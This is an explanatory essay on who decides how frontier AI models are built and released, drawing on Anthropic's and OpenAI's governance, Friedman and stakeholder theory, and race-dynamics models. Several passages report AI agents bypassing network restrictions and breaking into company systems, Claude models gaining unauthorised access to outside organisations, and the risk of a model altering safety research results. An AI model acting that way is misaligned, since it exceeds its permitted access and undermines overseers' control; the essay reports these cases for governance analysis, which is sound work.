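# Corporate responsibility for the direction and power of AI development

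## Who decides what in a frontier AI company

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model can answer questions, write computer code or carry out long tasks on its own. Training a frontier model takes so many chips, so much electricity and such scarce staff that only a few companies do it. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

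The companies sell different things. OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and charges other businesses to run its models in their own software. Google builds its Gemini models into its search engine, office programs and cloud services. Meta puts its models into its advertising-funded apps, and xAI offers the Grok chatbot. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. Anthropic sells its Claude models largely to businesses, and demand for Claude's coding ability has driven the company's growth. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and a company forecast of $10.9 billion for the second.

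### The organs of a company

Most of these firms are organized like ordinary companies. Shareholders own the company, elect its directors, and vote on mergers and changes to the charter, but they do not manage it. The board of directors hires and fires the chief executive, approves the strategy and the largest spending, and owes the company legal duties of care and loyalty. Boards usually delegate detailed work to committees, small groups of directors who each oversee one subject, such as accounts or pay. The chief executive runs the company from day to day and decides whatever the board has not reserved for itself. In a technology company that covers a great deal, including who works on what, which team gets the chips, and when a product is released. Safety staff test models, look for ways they could do harm, and report what they find, normally as advisers to an executive who makes the decision.

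OpenAI follows this pattern but also gives its non-profit foundation the power to halt a release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker found no immediately clear answer in Anthropic's share prospectus about who has the final say there. Kevin Frazier, director of an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told him that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board.

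Both companies also depart from the usual pattern in how their directors are chosen. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial arm, and a trust of financially disinterested people elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has no comparable body. It is part of Alphabet, so its head answers to Alphabet's chief executive, and Alphabet's board also oversees a search engine and an advertising business.

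Formal powers don't always determine who gets their way. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board has and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The episode showed that staff and investors can overturn a decision on which they have no vote. It was not a clean test of whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety.

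### One model, from research plan to restricted release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good example for tracing who decides what at each step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long technical document that accompanied the model, covers many of these steps.

A frontier AI company chooses a research direction before it builds a model, deciding which abilities to pursue and by what methods. The chief executive and the heads of research usually make this choice, and the board approves the outline. Leaders find it hard to abandon a direction on which they have staked the business, even though it is formally the easiest choice to reverse because it binds nobody outside the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", meaning AI that helps to build better AI, the core of Anthropic's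 business plan. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

The chief executive negotiates the contracts for computing power. These run for years because companies must reserve chips and data centres well ahead, and the sums are large enough that a board would normally have to approve them. The contracts are also hard to undo. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion of cash on hand. Anthropic could presumably resell or renegotiate some of that capacity, but it can meet commitments on this scale only if sales keep growing or investors keep providing money. A contract that executives sign one year can therefore make it harder to hold back a model in a later one.

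Research teams make most of the decisions about the training run. They first train the model to predict text from an enormous collection of text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Stopping a run is technically simple because the team can save the weights and resume later, but it leaves chips idle and loses time. Mythos Preview showed early signs of very strong general capabilities during training, and Anthropic continued while planning extra checks for the next stage.

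In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at smaller scale. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company gave two reasons for slowing down: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own rules. Nobody outside the company had to approve the pause or the restart.

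Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, often before or without public release. Employees may give the model access to the company's code and computers, where it can do damage. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely, to gain some assurance that the model would not harm internal systems. The review went well, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic nevertheless reports that it found problems in its own safety processes after using the model internally, and that early internal versions took a few "problematic actions".

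A day of review can miss problems, and so can longer testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long stretches. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. A company can end internal use almost at once, but it is harder to undo what the model has already done, such as changes to code that other systems now depend on.

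Meanwhile, safety staff do most of the testing, and the company chooses which outsiders to invite. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to examine dangers including hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic changed its plan after the hacking results showed that Mythos Preview could, without human help, find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers.

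Six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It offered access, for cybersecurity work only, to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic made this choice freely, and writes that it did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, which links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The company's leaders therefore made the most consequential decision about the model by their own judgement rather than by a written rule.

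How far a company can reverse a release depends on how it released the model. A company that serves its model over the internet can cut customers off in minutes, but one that publishes the weights, as DeepSeek does, cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

### When the government makes the last decision

The company normally also controls the final step, restricting or withdrawing a model. An exception came on 12 June 2026, when the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive covering two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers.

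Officials and Anthropic appear to have judged the danger differently. The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The withdrawal was reversible, but customers who had built work around the models lost access to them for more than two weeks.

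### Capability, power and risk

People who argue about such decisions often use three words interchangeably. The first, capability, is what a model can do when tested with good tools and effort. The tools and effort matter because a careless test finds less than the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

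Power is both what a system can bring about in the world, given its capability, access, scale and autonomy, and what it lets its controllers do. A fraud filter that can freeze accounts at a large bank has little capability by frontier standards but considerable power. In a separate risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered this sort of power, specifically the risk that a model with far-reaching access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research.

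Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. OpenAI weighs the "scale and probability of harm", and its definition of the most serious risks includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses.

Mythos Preview shows that a model's capability, the risk of its misuse and its developer's power don't always change together. The model's hacking capability is the same whoever uses it. Because only a limited set of partners under contract have access, the risk that a criminal uses it to attack a hospital is much smaller than it would be if anyone could sign up. Restricting access did not reduce Anthropic's own power, and arguably increased it, since the company alone chose which organisations would get help with their defences first.

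The same model also shows why better behaviour need not mean less risk. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, meaning the one that most reliably acted as intended, by essentially every measure it had. It also put the overall risk from misaligned behaviour at "very low, but higher than for previous models". There is no contradiction here. Suppose that a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does five times as much damage when it does. Expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, then rises two and a half times. (The numbers are invented. Nobody can yet measure either quantity that well.)

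### Why so much is left to the companies

Until the June directive, companies made nearly every decision described here, partly because they had information that outsiders lacked. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, while the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. Evaluators who can only send questions to a finished model do not learn what access it has inside the company or what it has done there. The paper proposes that companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and several chief executives have committed to hosting such assessments.

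Law also shapes these decisions. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and of the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. These rules require developers to assess severe risks, document their safeguards and report serious incidents. Neither requires a company to get a licence before training a model, or limits how capable the model may be. They also affect the release of a model more than the earlier stages of development. OpenAI applies its framework to models it has released, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get round human oversight.

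That leaves a gap at the stages where, by several accounts, danger is growing. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. It says it is not seeking to mandate requirements and wants to work out good practice with the industry. OpenAI went further in one respect. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though the company was still working on a framework to put that into practice.

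The June directive showed that governments have some power over AI companies. But officials used a tool designed to control exports, and applied it to finished models, after Anthropic had decided what to build, how to train it and when to launch.

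## Why company leaders might owe more than profit and legality

The law leaves many decisions about frontier models to executives and directors, so much depends on what they believe they owe to outsiders. One view is that they owe outsiders only honesty and obedience to the law, and that their real duty is to make money for the owners. The economist Milton Friedman (1970) gave the classic statement of this view in *A Friedman doctrine*, and many later theories of corporate duty are replies to it.

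### Friedman's case for profit within the rules

"Only people can have responsibilities," Friedman writes, so the duties of "business" must come down to the duties of executives. An executive works for the company's owners, who generally want to make as much money as they can while keeping to the law and to "ethical custom". If the executive instead gives up profit for a social purpose, for example by cutting pollution further than the law or the company's interests require, then shareholders receive less, customers pay more, or employees earn less. Friedman compares this to taxation, because the executive decides whom to tax, how much to take and how to spend the money, although nobody elected him to do so.

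He adds two practical objections. The executive may spend the money badly, since running a company well does not make someone an expert on inflation or poverty. The executive may also lose the chance to spend it, since shareholders can dismiss him and customers can move to a less scrupulous competitor.

Friedman's position is more qualified than the famous slogan that business has a social responsibility to increase its profits. Elrick and Thies, who studied how later writers use his argument, note that this wording appears only once in his writings, as a headline. In his full sentence, Friedman also requires companies to compete openly and "without deception or fraud".

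Friedman also leaves some room for conscience. Owners may set up an organisation for a purpose other than profit, such as a hospital, and its managers then serve that purpose. Under his argument, the directors of OpenAI's non-profit foundation may therefore put safety ahead of revenue. Individuals may also refuse to work for a company, or leave it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Friedman would not object, because Coxon gave up his own salary and not the shareholders' money.

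### Do law and markets already price the harm?

Friedman's argument works only if someone other than the executive has already dealt with harm to outsiders. Buyers and sellers can protect themselves, since in an ideal market, he writes, "all parties to such cooperation benefit or they need not participate". But a patient whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack was never a party to the sale of the AI model that the attacker used. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman called such cases "neighborhood effects" and accepted them as a possible reason for government to act. The argument in his article also assumes that governments have acted well enough for laws, taxes and the threat of lawsuits to make companies pay for the damage they do, so that an executive who pursues profit must take it into account.

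This premise is fairly plausible for common, moderate harms. A carmaker that sells faulty brakes will face lawsuits, recalls and lost customers, and it can estimate the cost in advance.

It is much less plausible that profit and the law give companies enough reason to prevent rare catastrophes. In an invented example, a company worth $500 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their own expected loss is at most $500 million a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $2 billion a year would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the owners. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, in which a company that could never pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. A severe enough catastrophe might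 also leave no working court in which to sue.

Customers and investors are unlikely to correct the problem, because they judge companies largely by their records. A careless company with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident each year has a 98 per cent chance of getting through twenty years without one. During that time it would look as safe as a careful competitor and make more money.

A defender of Friedman can reply that lawmakers should then fix the law, for instance by requiring safeguards or insurance in advance. That may well be the best remedy, but executives still have to decide what to do in the meantime. Friedman rejected the argument that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He wrote that people who make it have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get their way undemocratically. This is a strong objection when the problem is unemployment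 or pollution, which voters can see for themselves. It is weaker when the main evidence of a danger is inside a company and neither voters nor lawmakers have had a chance to consider it.

The premise is also weaker when companies help write their own rules. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing and incident reporting. They have modelled it on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, but no government agency would back it as the Securities and Exchange Commission backs the brokers' body. Companies can use their influence to make rules stricter. But if executives may lobby for weak rules and then claim credit for obeying them, requiring them to stay "within the rules" does little to protect anyone else. Friedman's ban on deception would rule out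 lying to lawmakers, but not ordinary lobbying.

Even if executives owe duties only to shareholders, those duties may go beyond making a profit. Friedman says that shareholders who care about a social cause can spend their own money on it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales answered in 2017 that this fails whenever a company can prevent a harm much more cheaply than its shareholders can repair it. For example, once a company has published a dangerous model's weights, no shareholder can use dividends to recall it. Shareholders who care about anything besides money, including their own safety, might reasonably want executives to withhold such a model.

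### Stakeholder theory and the problem of answering to everyone

Lawyers were arguing over these questions well before Friedman. Zingales, in *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*, traces the dispute to the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle sided with shareholders and E. Merrick Dodd with wider groups in the *Harvard Law Review*. The management scholar R. Edward Freeman set out the best-known modern alternative in his 1984 book *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach*. He defined a stakeholder as anyone who can affect, or is affected by, a company's pursuit of its aims. This includes shareholders, employees, customers, suppliers, lenders and local communities. In Freeman's view, managers should understand what each group has at stake and look for decisions that serve them together, without treating any group merely as a means of enriching another.

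In everyday business, Friedman's and Freeman's theories often recommend the same thing. *Who is Milton Friedman*, a textbook chapter from Boise State University, suggests that people may exaggerate the differences. Friedman approved, for example, of a large employer paying for amenities in a small town if this attracted good staff. The theories' recommendations differ when harming one group is profitable, and frontier AI can produce such cases on a large scale. If a company's model could disable power grids, its stakeholders by Freeman's definition include people in countries where it has no customers or staff.

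The standard objection to such a broad definition is that a manager who must serve everyone can justify almost anything. Releasing a powerful model helps customers and delaying it protects bystanders, so an executive can defend either decision as serving stakeholders. Berle had already warned in 1932 against giving up the duty to shareholders before anyone could offer a clear and enforceable duty to someone else. The economist Michael Jensen similarly argued in 2001 that managers with many goals and no rule for trading them off have no goal anyone can judge them against.

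Defenders of stakeholder theory can answer that managers balance competing interests all the time, and that shareholders in large companies often exercise little control anyway. They might add that an employee or neighbour has a claim even if managers are not perfectly accountable to owners. The objection still exposes a gap in Freeman's theory, which identifies whose interests count but gives little help in ranking them or in deciding who may complain when a manager gets the balance wrong. A narrower duty not to impose grave dangers on people who have not agreed to them is easier to state and check than a duty to balance every interest.

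### Four grounds for a wider duty

The most familiar reason to hold someone to such a duty is that they caused harm. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and hacking tests bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that no human directed the individual steps. But OpenAI built the agents and ran the tests, so it is the obvious party to hold responsible.

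The link between an AI company and a harm is weaker when a criminal misuses its model, because the harm also depends on the criminal's decision, but it does not disappear. Most people would blame a shopkeeper for selling a weapon to a customer who had just announced a plan to use it on someone. The easier a misuse is to predict, the closer an AI company comes to the shopkeeper's position. Executives sometimes add that a rival would have built the same model anyway. If that is true, their company made less difference, but it still built the model.

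Company leaders may also owe more because they know about dangers that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic learned of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability from its own tests, while the hospitals and banks that relied on vulnerable software had no way of knowing about it. Someone who alone can see a danger should at least warn the people it threatens. Although an executive may know little about inflation, an AI company's staff know more about its models than any regulator does, which weakens Friedman's point about competence.

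Superior technical knowledge supports a duty to investigate and disclose risks better than it supports a right to decide. An engineer who can estimate the chance of an accident has no special insight into how much risk other people should bear. Without a duty to investigate, a company could escape responsibility by not looking. In OpenAI's case, engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

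Being able to prevent harm can create a duty to do so, even for someone who did nothing to cause it. In *The Ethical Investor* (1972), John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann asked when a bystander must help a person in danger. They argued that the duty is stronger when the need is greater, when the bystander is closer to it and better able to help, and when anyone else is less likely to help. An AI company's leaders often meet all these conditions, since they can halt a training run that outsiders may not know about. The leaders' power to prevent harm is limited, however, because each company can slow only its own work, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out.

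Finally, a company's investors and staff gain when its models succeed, while people who never use the models share the danger. It seems fair that those who gain should also bear the costs. Taken alone, this is the weakest of the four grounds. ChatGPT's subscribers benefit too, and few people would hold each of them responsible for OpenAI's safety. A company that lost money on a dangerous model would also owe its victims no less than one that made a profit. Benefit is a good reason to make a company pay for safeguards and compensation, but it does not settle whether the company should have gone ahead with the model.

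When a factory causes pollution, a university scientist may discover the danger, a government inspector may have the power to stop it, and shoppers may benefit from the cheap goods. Many industries divide these roles among different people, but a frontier AI company usually causes the danger, learns of it first, has the power to stop it and earns the revenue. The case for a duty beyond profit and legality is therefore stronger there than in most businesses.

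### Many hands, and decisions made too early to be sure

An organisation's decisions often involve so many people that it is hard to say which of them should answer for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. The same problem arises in AI development. One team chooses the training tasks, another runs the tests, a third classes an incident as minor, and an executive approves a release based on their summaries. Each can truthfully say that the outcome depended on somebody else.

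Thompson proposed judging individuals by what they contributed and by whether they acted knowingly and freely. He rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top, because that can punish people for things they could not have known, and blaming the whole organisation, because that excuses each member. On this view, an executive cannot escape blame by pointing to the size of the committee, and a junior researcher who saw a danger and kept quiet may share the blame.

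Rosenbacke and colleagues turn a similar idea into a proposal. They think organisations give control away "one delegation at a time", until nobody is in a position to refuse. They would record a named owner for every consequential decision, along with the evidence, any challenge and the reply. They do not want to hold one person responsible for the failure of a whole institution, and the record should serve as a defence for a reasonable decision that turns out badly. But a company could name a convenient scapegoat, and the record guards against this only if it also covers the earlier decisions that made a release hard to refuse.

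David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes another problem, one of timing, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and users depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Anthropic's long contracts for computing power are an example of early commitments that become difficult to reverse.

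Collingridge advised decision-makers to expect mistakes and to prefer options they could easily correct, rather than to stop new technologies until people understood them. For an AI company, this favours a limited release over a wide one, and offering a model as an online service over publishing its weights. The dilemma also strengthens the moral case against waiting for the law, because executives control the technology when it is easiest to steer and lawmakers usually act only once steering has become hard. Caution can also do harm, because a company that holds back a safe model denies people its benefits on the basis of a guess.

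### What a worked-out standard looks like

The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, try to define what companies owe to people outside them when the law falls short. Under the principles, governments must protect people against abuses by others, including companies, and must prevent, investigate, punish and redress such abuses. Companies must respect human rights, a responsibility that goes beyond obeying national law. It applies even where a government cannot or will not enforce its own rules, a situation that Friedman's premise leaves out.

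Under Principle 15, which Shift's *Pillar 2* reproduces, a company needs a published policy, a process to "identify, prevent, mitigate and account for" its effects on human rights, and a way to remedy the harm it causes or contributes to. To identify harms, a company studies its actual and possible effects and consults the people who may suffer them. It then changes its plans and gives someone the responsibility and money to prevent harm. It accounts for its conduct by telling affected people and the public what it found and did. It can remedy harm by apologizing, compensating people or restoring what they have lost.

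The principles also distinguish three ways a company can be involved in a harm. A company that causes a harm should stop and repair it. One that contributes to a harm should end its contribution, help with the repair, and press the others involved to stop. If a harm is linked to a company's products only through another business, the company should use what influence it has but need not provide the remedy itself. OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's systems would seem to be a case of causing harm. Selling a model while ignoring clear signs of misuse looks more like contributing.

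The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, applied this approach to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). Its six steps for companies are to build responsible conduct into their policies, identify harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results, communicate what they have done, and provide or cooperate in remedies. The OECD says that all its members, 17 partner governments and the European Union back the guidance, but following it is voluntary.

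The OECD advises companies to make the board responsible for conduct on AI, open channels for staff complaints, and plan how to phase systems out safely. It also advises them to consider "reasonably foreseeable improper use or misuse" as well as intended uses, which covers much of the shopkeeper problem. OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups that lobbied over the text, called the guidance a useful resource but said it failed to identify AI's many human and environmental risks.

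Both standards are hard to apply to catastrophic risk. Nobody can compensate the victims of a disaster that kills a large part of humanity, so companies have to rely almost entirely on prevention. The UN principles reflect a similar concern, since under them companies should deal first with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreparable. They do not specify what chance of catastrophe is small enough to accept. The OECD suggests that companies set "risk-tolerance thresholds", which leaves this decision to company leaders.

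### Who elected them?

Many critics think company leaders should not be making that decision at all. In an October 2026 interview for a Politico podcast, Sam Altman explained how OpenAI's view of AI rules differed from Anthropic's. He said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people having agency (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). He was talking about harms such as hacks and scams, which he expects good uses to outweigh many times over. He also said that restricting access too severely would harm people by denying them the benefits and control over their future. But he said society should accept "bounded risks" that it understands, not "the really catastrophic risk".

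"Nobody elected Altman to make that choice," Austin replied. She cites polls in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, 63 per cent supported pausing AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. The polls show broad support for outside control, but they don't measure how much risk people would accept from a particular model. Altman himself raised a related concern in August 2026, when he warned against control of AI ending up with a handful of companies or people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

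This is Friedman's complaint about unelected taxation, used to support a different conclusion. Friedman wanted executives to leave social choices to government and focus on making money, whereas Austin wants representative and accountable institutions to take those choices away from them. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, goes further and argues that public debate about chief executives' opinions and character suits them because it replaces debate about regulating their companies. She has a point, but until regulators make these decisions, the judgement of those who make them still matters. They even have to judge which risks are bounded and which are catastrophic, and OpenAI's staff took about two months to understand what the company's own agents were doing.

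An executive cannot solve the problem by declining to choose. If Altman refused to decide how much risk is acceptable, OpenAI would still train its next model with some safeguards, and so would still accept some level of risk. Doing only what the law requires is also a choice to accept any danger that lawmakers have not yet dealt with. The democratic objection therefore bears more on how executives should choose than on whether they should. They can publish their reasons and evidence, ask for public rules, and avoid steps that would leave voters nothing to decide. A delay usually keeps more options open than a release that nobody can reverse, although people who would have benefited sooner have to wait.

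It is also not always clear what deferring to the public would mean. Shortly before the companies signed their voluntary safety agreement at the White House in September 2026, President Trump threatened them with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development, Austin reports. Trump had won an election, but polls supported the opposite position. An executive who wanted to follow the public's wishes would have had to decide whether the president's position or the polls, neither of which was law, expressed them.

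## Choosing which systems to build and how fast

An executive who accepts a duty to outsiders has to decide whether to build a system and, if so, how quickly. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI say that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they still build it. They usually defend this by arguing that others would build it regardless, and with less care.

### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

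In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a careful company at the frontier can publish its safety methods, attract the best staff and so push competitors to match it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it can make the overall risk lower than if Anthropic did not exist.

The argument needs three premises: rivals could soon build much the same system (replaceability), the company is safer than they are by enough to make a difference, and its presence does not speed them up so much that the safety gain disappears.

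Some invented numbers show how the premises interact. Suppose that without the company, the first extremely powerful system carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the company joins, it has a 40 per cent chance of building that system first, and its version would carry a 6 per cent risk. Joining therefore lowers the overall risk to 8.4 per cent. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, adding two percentage points to each developer's risk, the total rises to 10.4 per cent and the company should have stayed out. If rivals also copy its safeguards, cutting their risk by three points, the total falls to 8.6 per cent.

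There is decent evidence that when one company holds back a system, another will release a similar one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's view that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the public arrival of capable chatbots by some months, but did not prevent it.

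The replaceability argument is weaker when applied to all the leading companies together, since each can cite the others. Each may be right that its own withdrawal would change little, but a joint withdrawal could change a great deal. The argument is also weaker for particular projects than for general ability. A rival that is likely to succeed with chatbots wouldn't necessarily build an automated AI researcher just as soon.

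The evidence for a safety lead is mixed. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', OpenAI made the same promise, which is how a race to the top should work. Amodei also says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in.

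A lead over rivals may also not be enough for safety. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other systems, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Amodei considers these less severe than OpenAI's case. But Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

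The premise about acceleration is the weakest, and Amodei concedes part of the point. He writes that leading gives a company more power to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws competitors into two races, one towards better safety practice and one towards superintelligence. He would rather Anthropic set an example from second place. Amodei accepts that this would work to some extent, but with less influence.

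*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That finding does not measure how much Anthropic's progress speeds up others, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of this effect. A company whose argument depends on the effect ought to be trying to estimate it.

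At most, then, the argument supports keeping a careful company near the frontier. It does not justify each new model the company builds, or a faster pace than competition with its nearest careless rival requires.

### A race that neither company wants

Two companies can both prefer a slower pace and still race. In this example with invented numbers, they compete for profits worth 100 points. If they move at the same speed, they get 50 each. If one races while the other goes slowly, the racer gets 80 and the other 20. The chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent if both go slowly, 15 per cent if one races and 30 per cent if both do. Each company's leaders count a catastrophe as a loss of 100 points to themselves, so they subtract 2, 15 or 30 points from their profits.

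| Illustrative payoffs (A, B) | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 48, 48 | 5, 65 |
| **A races** | 65, 5 | 20, 20 |

Company A does better by racing whether B goes slowly (65 rather than 48) or races (20 rather than 5). B reasons the same way, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma: both race and get 20, although both would prefer the 48 that each would get if both went slowly.

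A penalty for racing of more than 17 points, in fines or lost contracts, makes going slowly the better choice for a company whatever the other company does. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 34 points to have the same effect.

Verification can work even without a fine if each company will speed up once it learns that the other has cheated. A company that cheats then gets the payoff from racing alone only until its rival finds out and speeds up too. If payoffs build up evenly over time, a company gains by cheating only if the cheating stays hidden for more than about 62 per cent of the period. Inspectors working inside the company could probably detect it much sooner.

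The dilemma also depends on what the leaders care about. If each counted a catastrophe as a loss of 250 points instead of 100, each would go slowly whatever the other did, even without a treaty or inspector. Because of the judgment-proof problem, leaders who count only the owners' losses will be too ready to race. If they also count harm to outsiders, they may find that the race is less severe than they thought, or that there is no race.

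Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team whose skill minus safety is highest wins, and *s* is the probability that its system is safe. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* (enmity) is how much a team minds a rival winning. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

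If no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, a team that gives up a little safety is slightly more likely to win, but its system will be slightly worse if it does. With *n* teams, each therefore chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*ne*), or full safety if that figure exceeds one. Two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) with μ = 1 would each choose a safety level of one half, making the chance of disaster 50 per cent. With five such teams, it would be 80 per cent. If the two enemies minded losing only half as much, both would choose full safety.

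More surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when the teams know one another's skill. The leading team can then take only as many precautions as its lead allows, because a rival would otherwise overtake it by taking fewer. For the same two enemies, the average chance of disaster rises to two thirds.

The model leaves out inspections, penalties and repeated dealings, and it assumes that one winner takes everything, so its percentages are not forecasts. But it does give a reason to be cautious about the phrase "someone worse", because a company that believes its rivals would be terrible winners has high enmity in the model's sense, which leads it to give up more safety to beat them. Inspectors can confirm that a company follows safety rules without revealing how far ahead it is, which is the knowledge that does damage in the model.

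### The promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet protect them adequately, even if no other company did the same. The promise appeared in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required protections. The company reserved the right to loosen these limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

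The second version, of October 2024, made the promise more detailed and more conditional. If Anthropic could not provide the required safeguards, it would use temporary ones, and if those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model or impose other severe restrictions. A footnote added that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer crossed a dangerous threshold without comparable protection. The footnote relied on the replaceability argument, reasoning that Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to act.

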